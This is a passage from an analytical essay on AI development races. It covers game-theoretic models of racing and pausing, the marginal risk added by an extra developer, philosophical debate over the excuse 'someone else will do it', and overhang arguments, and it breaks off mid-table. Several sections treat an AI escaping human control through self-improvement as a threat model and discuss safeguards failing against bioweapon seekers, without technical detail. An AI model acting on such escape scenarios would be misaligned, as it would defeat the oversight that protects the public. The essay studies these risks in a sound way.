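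Dziuda gives the same explanation in UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the research. Two of the three economists work at Harris, a policy school. Tan's two players are caught in the same position, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that the number of competitors can push an industry into it.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but its effect on the chance of doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, some of the extra resources go to safety and the chance of doom falls, but above it the chance rises. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the chance of doom in an industry with few firms. UChicago Harris reports that the economists would consider limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

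According to UChicago Harris, adding a government-sponsored lab that put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. A private firm that could convincingly commit to caution would also lead its rivals to slow down. This is more hopeful than Gan's baseline, where the other labs don't change their speed if one lab slows down slightly.

The fragmentation result applies when the industry's total resources stay the same. It therefore fits the breakup of one large lab into three better than the entry of a new lab with $10 billion of its own. A new lab increases both the number of firms and the total they can spend, so its effect could differ.

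### A leader that waits

In the races so far, firms choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can slow down, see what the follower does, and speed up again. Each of two firms chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for a race, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow with the distance, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

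Profits, however, give firms a reason to race. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β. A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that keeps pace with the threshold. If both firms race, each firm's profits therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both kept pace. If a firm takes its rival's speed as given, racing adds (1 − g)α to the growth rate of its profits.

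These two amounts separate three regions. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold cannot settle into a joint slow pace.
- If it lies between the two amounts, there are two equilibria. Both firms may race forever, or both may follow a strategy of pacing.
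- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

The first boundary can be very high by the public's standards. If a joint race would make profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than joint pacing, the firms could not sustain a slow pace until the effective hazard reached 0.2 a year, or about an 18 percent annual chance of disaster. The firms in this model count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society.

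Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may keep advancing for a while, then pauses until either the safety threshold or the follower reaches it. If the threshold arrives first, the leader advances with it while the follower keeps closing the gap. Once the firms are level, they wait for the threshold if necessary, then advance with it together. But restraint is much easier to start early. If safety is too far behind at the start, the leader races forever, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure to the hazard.

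In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9, so both equilibria are possible. The leader is on the threshold with a small lead. Its future is worth 0.345, in units of its current profits, if it races at once. If it slows down and the follower also slows down once it catches up, the same parameters give about 0.370. If it slows down and the follower keeps racing, it gets 0.340 and loses its lead. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after drawing level. A follower that hurries to catch up can make slowing down more attractive to the leader, because it shortens the leader's wait.

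Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. In the middle region, firms can also keep to the slow pace because each expects its rival to respond to any breach by racing forever. None of this guarantees pacing, since racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

The threat works less well when firms hide what they have built. In another version of the model, a firm keeps each new system internal for a fixed time, and only deployed systems earn profits, create danger or become visible to the rival. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing fails at low hazard however short the delay, is possible at high hazard however long the delay, and is possible at hazards in between only if the delay is short. If the hazard in the earlier example were a constant 0.9 above the threshold,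 the longest workable delay would be about 0.6 units of time, which is enough to build a secret lead about three times the leader's original one.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside labs could shorten the delay. This reverses the lesson about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams cannot respond to what they learn about each other, because a firm that can respond to a breach needs to see it. The version with hidden systems also treats unreleased models as harmless, which is hard to accept for a system that its developer uses every day.

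### Whose system creates the danger

The hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends only on the more capable firm. A follower could double its capability without directly adding danger, as long as it stayed behind. It affects the hazard only by influencing the leader, which may keep advancing to protect its position or slow down if it expects the follower to join it.

That assumption suits a danger that begins at some unknown level of capability, such as an AI that becomes able to improve itself rapidly and escape control. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model of this case. Two firms advance until they stop, and neither can restart. The hazard comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. A firm continues as long as further development raises its profits proportionally faster than it adds hazard. For example, it continues if another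 month of development would permanently raise profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent chance of disaster.

In this model, further progress is usually more valuable to the leader when its rival is more advanced, and never less valuable. Two firms therefore push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they go no further than the point where a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped. The monopolist's stopping point matters for the complaint against leaders because even a firm with no followers would accept some existential risk.

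If each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a "crazy type" that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. At middling levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once.

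Other models include risk from systems besides the leader's. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own share of the hazard. Emery-Xu and colleagues begin with a race in which only the winner's safety matters, then let the loser affect the risk too. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's. They attribute this to a public-good effect, since one state's safety efforts protect both and each can rely on the other's.

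Whether a race model can treat the follower's system as harmless depends on the catastrophe. The leader will probably be the first to build an AI that can escape by improving itself. But a group that wants help with an engineered virus needs only an AI that is good enough, and a follower with weak safeguards might supply it. Race models that assume the follower's system is harmless omit this second risk.

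### How large a lead is safest

In the two-team race described by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead never increases the danger, because the leader has less need to cut safety. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), an unfinished bachelor's thesis, adds economic growth to that race. In its model, AI makes people richer but also more likely to die, and richer people are less willing to gamble with their lives. With a large enough lead, the leader can win while taking only as much risk as a benevolent planner would. In one of Currie's calculations, a leader with half that lead has to use AI so aggressively to keep the follower out that the chance of survival falls from 67 to 25 percent. Currie concedes that the lead has no clear real-world unit, and consumption in that example grows about a millionfold, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

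A lead looks less reassuring if the follower can deploy a dangerous system before it has caught up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't use the technology unless it catches up, so a lasting gap keeps the risk down. Between bitter rivals, a follower that isn't far behind will cut corners on safety because a gamble offers its best chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

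On this account, the most dangerous follower badly wants to beat the leader and can do so only by being reckless. A follower far behind has little to gain from recklessness, and one level with the leader has less need of it. In Armstrong's race, the leader cuts its own safety enough to make recklessness pointless for the follower, so it never faces a reckless challenge.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can reduce risk less than expected, or even increase it, if it leads states to use versions they would otherwise have avoided. Similarly, the labs in Gan's work sometimes respond to extra safety work by speeding up.

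*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) also models a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer. But when the rewards for coming first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. One plausible reason is that a laggard close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead may not find the offer worth making.

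### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think any lab would lose too much by stopping often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that this description no longer fits once the players give enough weight to the chance that their own AI will destroy them.

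In the essay's model, two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes. The first side to build one loses control of it with probability p, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise, that side gains W and the other loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives the payoffs to one side, in units of W, when D is nine times W.

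| | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both sides build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| The rival builds alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5 percent, this side does better by building whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, it should still build if the rival builds, but if the rival pauses it prefers to pause too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate and otherwise settle for rabbits. The game changes at the point where building alone stops being worthwhile:

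p = W/(W + D).

That is 10 percent when doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent when it is 99 times as bad.

In their earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh divide races in the same way. A firm that faces a low risk keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, while one that faces a high risk prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. They quote an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was open to advocating a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both men were sincere, they have the preferences of players in a stag hunt.

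The preemption game Tan describes covers only the last two rows of the table, because each player in the game expects its rival to build. The dispute is over whether a side can ever expect its rival to pause.

Two opponents quoted in the essay think mutual restraint cannot hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be extremely unstable because a side that broke out of it could gain a decisive advantage, and a delay of a few months might leave the other side permanently behind. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence offers no guide because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so the losing side would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

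The essay correctly answers that the point where the game changes doesn't depend on how bad losing is, but the fear of losing still determines how much trust a pause requires. With the payoffs in the table and a 20 percent chance of doom, a side should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to do the same. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would rise to 71 percent. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, and Aschenbrenner's point about breakout is strongest there.

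Readers questioned the payoffs too. One noted that someone who would otherwise die of old age might place a very high value on getting superintelligence soon, so the risk would have to be higher before restraint became the better choice. Another dropped the assumption that only the first system matters. If the loser's AI could also escape control, pausing could be the better choice even against a rival that builds, at least when the risk is high. A follower would then have a selfish reason to hold back, which it lacks if only the leader's system is dangerous.

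### People playing the race

Role-playing games offer some evidence about how people behave when they cannot solve for an equilibrium. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies and make decisions as the technology advances. Over four years and 43 games, its facilitators found that races tended to destabilise play. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

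The fragile agreements fit a stag hunt with poor monitoring, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma. The facilitators relied on their own experience of the sessions, which were exercises for the participants, not controlled experiments. Testing whether a close follower makes a leader reckless would require many races that differed only in the size of the lead. The players would also need something real to lose, since people may take risks in a game that they would avoid in reality.

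## How much risk one more developer adds

A lab in third place can defend itself without a theory of how AI races work. It can argue that the danger already exists and that its marginal risk, the difference between the chance of catastrophe with the lab and without it, is small.

### A measure from the debate on open models

The idea of judging AI by marginal risk comes largely from an argument over whether developers should publish their models' weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, summarises a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others that urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned that advice into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They criticised researchers who showed that a language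 model could accurately describe a dangerous pathogen but did not check whether a web search gave the same information.

The procedure has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could meet it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies had left the analysis incomplete. They also applied the procedure to two threats. They found that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long used such tools. Open models added considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone with a laptop could run a model adapted to one victim. Both findings date from early 2024, and the first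 depends on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote about misuse and set AI takeover aside in a footnote. They also warned that their procedure could not weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Web search is a steady baseline for their measure because it will exist whatever a frontier lab does. If the lab instead compares its model with those its rivals may build next year, the baseline is less steady, because the lab's own conduct helps determine whether those models get built.

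### The arithmetic

Suppose each developer has an independent 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Two developers bring the total to 1.99 percent, and a third raises it to 2.97 percent. The third has added 0.98 of a percentage point, or about a third of the total. If each developer's risk is p, the third adds

p(1 − p)<sup>2</sup>,

because its failure changes the outcome only if neither of the others fails.

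| Risk from each developer | Total with two | Total with three | Added by the third | Third's addition as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 33% |
| 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 30% |
| 33.3% | 55.6% | 70.4% | 14.8 points | 21% |
| 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 14% |
| 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 3% |

A third developer adds the most risk when each developer has a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe. Above that level, the third adds less, because the first two already make catastrophe so likely that its probability has little room to rise.

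A reader gave a numerical example in a comment on *Marginal risk is BS*, a 2026 essay by the AI researcher David Krueger. Each developer in the example has an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone. If it builds one, there is a 10 percent chance that it has aligned the system well enough to prevent this. The first superintelligence built determines the outcome, since an aligned one would prevent misaligned ones from arising later. With one developer, the chance that everyone dies is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. With two, the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence is 96 percent, and the chance that everyone dies rises to 86.4 percent. With three, it is 89.28 percent. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points because it makes a superintelligence more likely only in the 4 percent of cases where the other two fail to build one.

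The reader gave all three developers the same ability, but a follower is weaker by definition. If the third has a 20 percent chance of building a superintelligence, it adds 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.72 percentage points, bringing the total to 87.12 percent. That is a hundredth of what the first developer added, and in a world of 8 billion people it amounts to an expected 58 million deaths.

When the three developers are equals, each can count itself as the third and truthfully say that the risk would be only 2.88 percentage points lower without it. Together, these three reductions account for 8.64 of the 89.28 points of total risk, which leaves more than 80 points not attributed to any developer. If each developer carries a 1 percent risk instead, the three reductions account for 2.94 of the 2.97 points. The excuse that one developer adds little risk is therefore most persuasive when the total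 risk is greatest.

These calculations treat each developer's failure as independent, but labs use similar methods, and one misunderstanding about those methods could cause them all to fail. If each lab's 1 percent risk came entirely from such a shared flaw, a third lab would add nothing to the total. If half came from a shared flaw and half from the lab's own mistakes, the third would add about half a percentage point.

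If AI systems would all fail because of the same flaw, one more developer seems less dangerous, but nobody's system can be relied on if that flaw is real. Suppose three systems each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 27.1 percent, and the chance that they all fail is 0.1 percent. If they have a single cause, both chances are 10 percent. A shared cause is therefore preferable for people who fear that one rogue system could end the world, while those who expect sound systems to restrain a rogue one should prefer variety, which is also a reason to welcome a developer with different methods. Kapoor and colleagues make a milder version of this point, noting that open models are easier to adapt and so may reduce failures that affect many applications at once.

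### Dangers that need only a good enough system

The 0.72-point figure depends on the assumption that only the first superintelligence matters. That assumption fits the risk of an AI escaping human control, but not the risk of an engineered virus, because a weaker model may be enough to help make one.

Suppose all three models can help someone make a biological weapon, and each lab's safeguards independently fail against 1 percent of determined attackers. An attacker whom one lab refuses can try the next, so about 3 in every 100 get help from at least one lab. If the third lab has the weakest model but stops only half of the attackers, about 51 in every 100 get help, and 49 of those would have got none without the third lab. Its model's lower capability doesn't reduce this risk, because the model can still help make the weapon.

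The follower's excuse can still hold for misuse if someone has already released a comparable model with no effective safeguards, because most attackers can then get what they need without the follower. The added risk depends on how the follower's model compares with the most easily obtained model that is capable enough for the attack. The best model in the world may be irrelevant if its developer guards it well.

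A follower can add more risk if it publishes its model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users of open models can remove safeguards by further training, that the developer usually cannot see how people use the model, and that nobody can recall the copies. They cite Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as evidence that limits on who may use published weights are hard to enforce. They also caution against treating every closed model as safe, since attackers can sometimes defeat those safeguards too.

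A follower can also increase the number of AI systems in use. That number may hardly change if the follower only takes customers from the leader, though the systems' safeguards may change. But if it charges a tenth of the leader's price, many people may start using AI for work they would not have given it before. Each extra deployment adds to the state hazard Gan describes, even if the frontier does not advance.

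A follower can also become a leader, so judging a lab only by its current model would miss the danger from what it is trying to build. In the example, a lab with a 20 percent chance of building a superintelligence adds 0.72 points of risk, but it would add 2.88 points if its chance rose to 80 percent.

The pressure a follower puts on the leader may matter more than any of this. In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, a close follower makes the leader careless even if the follower builds nothing. In the superintelligence example, if the follower's presence made all three developers hurry and cut each one's chance of aligning its system from 10 to 8 percent, the probability of doom would rise to 89.06 percent. The follower would have added 2.66 percentage points, nearly four times as much as its own chance of success implies. Nobody knows whether a two-point drop is realistic, but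 even a modest effect on the other labs can outweigh the follower's direct contribution.

### Krueger's objections

Krueger compares an AI developer to a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Its security is so poor that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. If the staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless, Krueger thinks it is obvious that this gives them no excuse.

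Krueger is right about the laboratory, but someone who counted only marginal risk would also want to close it. One such laboratory has an 11.4 percent chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21.4 percent chance between them, so each adds about 10 percentage points to the total. The pandemics are far from overdetermined. An effect is overdetermined when it would have happened even if any one of the people who caused it had acted differently. Krueger's comparison is much less apt for a developer whose rivals would probably cause the same catastrophe anyway.

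Krueger also argued that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. He doubted that this reduction could make an unacceptable chance of extinction acceptable. The superintelligence example was a reply to this step, since its third developer accounts for about a thirty-first of the total risk. Krueger agreed that his sum was too naive and that several developers can overdetermine a catastrophe. He added that his estimate works better when the risks are small, and that shared technology makes the risks correlated. In the footnote he later added to the essay, he also noted that more developers mean fiercer competition, which works in the other direction.

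The correction weakens his division of the total risk but hardly affects his conclusion. Few people who would refuse a 10 percent chance of extinction would accept an extra 2.88 percentage points because others were responsible for the other 86.4.

His objection about small steps needs no such correction. A company that cannot justify one large increase in risk can reach the same total through several small ones if it measures each against the current level of risk. Under a rule that allows any release adding no more than half a percentage point to the existing risk, twenty releases could add 10 points. Risk rises faster with several companies, because each one's release becomes part of the baseline for the rest. In Krueger's example, ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, for a combined increase of 10 percent. He suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would make more sense for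 a single developer, but says he has never seen anyone propose one.

One could instead fix the baseline, say at the risk on a certain date, and count all the risk added since. That closes the loophole but can lead to pointless restraint, because a company that withholds a model no better than one already free to download protects almost nobody. A limit on the total risk that all companies may add would avoid both problems, though someone would have to measure the risk and divide up the allowance.

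Krueger's most fundamental objection is that marginal reasoning works against cooperation. He argues that developers should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and that judging each developer while taking its rivals' conduct as given makes the lack of an agreement seem natural. The reader who corrected his arithmetic accepted this, and added that having more developers also makes it more likely that one will break any agreement.

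Another reader thought Krueger had missed the real argument for a lab such as Anthropic, which is that people build advanced AI because they think their presence improves the odds of a good future, not because they think they add only a little risk. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an official standard, which some companies have written into their safety policies, and not any individual's reasons.

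The second reader's argument in effect claims that a lab's marginal risk is negative, and the superintelligence example shows how much better than its rivals such a lab would have to be. If the third developer is as likely as the others to build a superintelligence and to come first, but has a 50 percent chance of aligning it, its entry lowers the chance of doom from 86.4 to 76.1 percent, because the careful lab sometimes wins in place of a careless one. With a 15 percent chance of alignment, the third developer would still beat its rivals' 10 percent but would increase the total risk, because it also makes it more likely that somebody builds a superintelligence. It breaks even at about 19 percent, and would need to do better still if its arrival made the others hurry. At most one of the three labs can be more careful than both of the others, even if each believes that it is.

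### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Philosophers debated this excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover remarks that people could defend almost any wrong this way, since someone will always be willing to work even as a hired killer. But he thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find the argument very hard to refute.

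Part of Glover's answer concerns harms spread too thinly for anyone to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but all the villagers go hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm. A lab that raises everyone's chance of death by 0.72 percentage points is in the same position as each bandit, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that no particular person would notice.

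The principle helps less when an act truly changes nothing. One more vote does not change who wins an election decided by a thousand votes, and Glover accepts this. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, Glover holds that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference. But many acts that seem to make no difference have further effects that matter.

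The weapons scientist could do useful research instead. A principled refusal may also change how colleagues regard weapons work, which failing to get the job would not. Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job in order to do it slowly, but warns that long pretence is hard to confine to one part of life. He admits that these effects can be too weak to settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do little good by refusing, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter greatly. A frontier AI company is closer to Russell, since governments and rival companies would certainly notice if it closed its research programme because it thought the work too dangerous.

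Glover also considered effects that reinforce themselves. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls and even fewer people buy it. Similarly, votes for a losing party can matter because a very poor result discourages its supporters at the next election. An extra AI developer could start such a process if its arrival persuades investors and governments that the race has no limit, and a developer's withdrawal could start one in the other direction.

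Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, considered a case in which two men shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. If one man had not fired, the victim would still have died, so neither made things worse for him. Parfit rejected dividing the harm between the men, and argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. On that view, a developer could be acting wrongly even if its rivals would have caused the catastrophe anyway.

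Shelly Kagan is just as critical of equal shares. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), he objects that a person's share of a group's total does not show what that person's act changed. In the case of the three equal developers, dividing the blame for the 89.28 percent risk would assign each nearly 30 percentage points, although removing any one of them would lower the risk by only 2.88. Kagan also sees difficulties with group duties, since it is unclear what someone should do when the group's duty conflicts with their own. He prefers to argue that, in cases such as pollution from thousands of factories, it only appears that no single act matters.

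Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) says that the mistake had been his own and that the effects of single acts are enough. He distinguishes what would be right if a person knew all the facts from what is right given the evidence. In the first sense, the two gunmen together acted wrongly, because the victim would have lived if neither had fired, but neither acted wrongly individually, because neither could have saved him alone. Parfit thinks the second sense should guide decisions and blame. In that sense, each gunman acted wrongly if he did not know about the other, since he had every reason to think he was killing someone.

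The case is harder when each gunman knows that the other will fire. Parfit says that if they agreed on it beforehand, each acted wrongly in making the agreement, because he made the other more likely to shoot. If they made no agreement and would lose nothing by holding fire, each should still do so as long as there is any chance that the other will too, since this cannot make the outcome worse and might save the victim. If holding fire requires a sacrifice and the other is certain to shoot, the sacrifice achieves nothing, and under Parfit's theory an individual gunman no longer has to make it.

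Parfit rejected the idea that blame comes in a fixed amount to be divided. Two murderers, for example, do not each deserve half the blame. He also recommended that people whose acts do a little harm to a great many others imagine the same total harm falling on a few. For the weak follower in the superintelligence example, that would mean picturing 58 million deaths instead of a slightly higher risk for everyone alive.

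The book chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects the group view that Parfit defended in 1984 and suggests that the agent's intentions, rather than the consequences, separate wrong acts from permissible ones in such cases. Two labs that add the same risk could then differ morally, if one wanted to make the technology safer and the other wanted only to profit from it before a catastrophe. That may be a fair way to judge people, but outsiders cannot easily verify a company's intentions, and those intentions do not change the risk to the public.

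The risk a developer adds depends heavily on how likely it is to be replaced if it quits. If a follower that quits has a 90 percent chance of being replaced by an equal, its marginal risk falls from 0.72 percentage points to 0.072. That is still an expected 5.8 million deaths, a great deal to weigh against a company's profits. An opponent could reply that the company's products also save lives, or that its replacement would be worse. Both are good replies if true, but each needs its own evidence.

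Developers can also cooperate more easily than the people in Parfit's examples, who often cannot communicate. A company can publicly promise to stop if its rivals stop, and it loses little if they refuse. It can support a common rule while continuing to compete. A company that lobbies against such a rule has a much weaker excuse because, like the gunman who agrees beforehand, it makes the others more likely to carry on.

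Glover's last worry, according to Pomona College, is that the excuse could do harm by becoming popular, even if it is sometimes sound. People who believed it would use it to justify terrible things on poor evidence that they made no difference. One philosophical response is to keep the excuse secret, but companies that publish their safety policies could hardly do that. They could instead require strong evidence before anyone relies on it, including evidence that a rival would go ahead even if the company held back.

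## The case that a lab's advance makes others safer or better off

Some developers believe that the world is safer with them at the frontier, or that what they build will do others enough good to justify the danger. If they are right, an advance has a positive externality, because rivals and the public benefit without paying for it.

### A careful lab at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), an early statement of the safety argument, says that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers need access to such systems to study them. Since few outsiders can afford to train one, the argument goes, a lab that cares about safety has to build its own. Supporters add that a lab at the frontier can show that a precaution is affordable, which makes it harder for rivals to refuse to adopt it, and that lawmakers listen to companies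 that make the technology.

The argument works only if dangerous behaviour appears while people can still contain it, less careful labs adopt the findings, and the lab helps other labs more than it hurries them. These conditions don't clearly require the lab to be in the lead, since a lab a few months behind can study most of what the leader's previous model could do. Anthropic at first held back in this way. It trained a version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released Claude only when the gap to other public models had narrowed.

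Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included a successful, careful AI lab in his "playbook" for reducing AI risk. When he discussed the playbook with readers in 2023, one objected that a careful lab at the frontier puts competitive pressure on the front-runner. The reader thought that OpenAI had hardly any other competitors at its level, and guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer over nine months, mainly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner.

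Karnofsky agreed that the effect was real but thought it was small when many companies were already competing. He also doubted that releasing a product months early would bring transformative AI forward by as much. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its research would have continued and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, but policymakers would have started paying attention later. He had been more worried about acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT attracted money and competitors, and he remained ambivalent.

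Neither of them had measurements. Karnofsky's reply applies better to a tenth competitor than to a second. It also applies better to a lab that keeps pace than to one that sets the pace, because a lab that takes the lead gives every rival a new target, however many rivals there are.

The reader's second objection was that a careful lab may end up opposing rules that would slow it substantially, because it needs investors and talented staff, who may not come if it loudly calls for everyone to slow down. Karnofsky answered that a rule affecting every company need not hurt any one of them, and that large firms in other industries have supported rules that slowed them down. Without such rules, a lab that tests for longer than its rivals loses time on every model. The more careful it is, the harder it will be for it to stay at the frontier and keep the influence it sought by being there.

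In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that people who do not build AI systems every day badly misjudge how easily a neat theory about AI can turn out wrong, and he used this against theories that predict disaster. Haggstrom replied in *Full speed ahead!* that if Amodei has learned from working inside the lab why those predictions will fail, he owes the public an explanation. That is a fair demand, because knowledge gained at the frontier makes other people safer only if they can check it and use it.

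### Steady progress and stored-up compute

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power and ideas that would let developers build much stronger AI. Bostrom warns that if AI development pauses while hardware and algorithms keep improving, it could resume with explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress. The world would also have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern them.

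Gan's equations for research speed give an idea of the size of the jump. Suppose labs that would finish the takeoff in 18 months first stop capability research for 12, while the supply of chips keeps doubling every six months. They restart with four times the compute and at twice the pace, and finish in about 11 months. The pause delays the end by only 5 months, from month 18 to month 23, and shortens the dangerous period by more than a third. If the supply of chips had also stopped growing during the pause, the takeoff would have lasted 18 months and ended in month 30.

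In Gan's model, the squeeze does no harm in itself, because the danger of a step does not depend on its speed. Safety researchers have also gained a year. The overhang argument therefore needs a further premise, either that fast steps are more dangerous than slow ones or that researchers learn little until they can study the stronger systems.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, used an overhang argument to defend that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). The method trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and it made chatbots far more useful. Christiano argued that without it, people would have underestimated existing models for longer, and change would have come more abruptly once they noticed. Later that year he wrote that a global, lasting and enforced pause could greatly reduce the risk. The pause he described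 included a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware, which would stop the stock of compute from building up.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports two other benefits that the philosopher Ord sees in steady progress. A lab a year behind stays about a year behind, whereas a sharp acceleration could put the first lab to reach it many effective years ahead. Gradual progress also lets people see the danger in existing systems, rather than having to extrapolate as they do today. Ord thinks this could help the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence.

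These are reasons to prefer gradual progress to a sudden jump, but they seldom justify a particular lab's advance. If one lab holds back while its rivals continue, the rivals use the available chips and little overhang builds up. An impressive new model may even increase the stock of chips by attracting money for more data centres. The argument works best against a general pause that lets chip production continue and has a fixed end date.

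### Getting through the dangerous period sooner

Speed could also make people safer by shortening the time they spend in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled this for human-made existential risks in general, including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. Technology passes through a series of levels, A, each with its own hazard per year, δ(A). If progress at a given level has speed Ȧ, the cumulative hazard is

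X = ∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA,

and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e<sup>−X</sup>. Faster progress makes Ȧ larger and X smaller. This is true even if the next level is more dangerous than the present one, because civilization has to pass through that level sooner or later. People living at the time would see the danger rise and might wrongly conclude that speed had worsened their long-run chances. The exception is a world in which X is infinite. Catastrophe is then certain anyway, though a permanent increase in speed can sometimes make X finite.

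All this assumes state hazard. For step hazard, which they call transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the yearly hazard by Ȧ<sup>ζ</sup>, where the exponent ζ measures how strongly danger responds to speed. An invented example shows how much depends on ζ. Suppose the world faces a hazard of 1 percent a year for 50 years and then becomes safe, which gives it a 61 percent chance of survival. Doubling the speed cuts the 50 years to 25, with these results:

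| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
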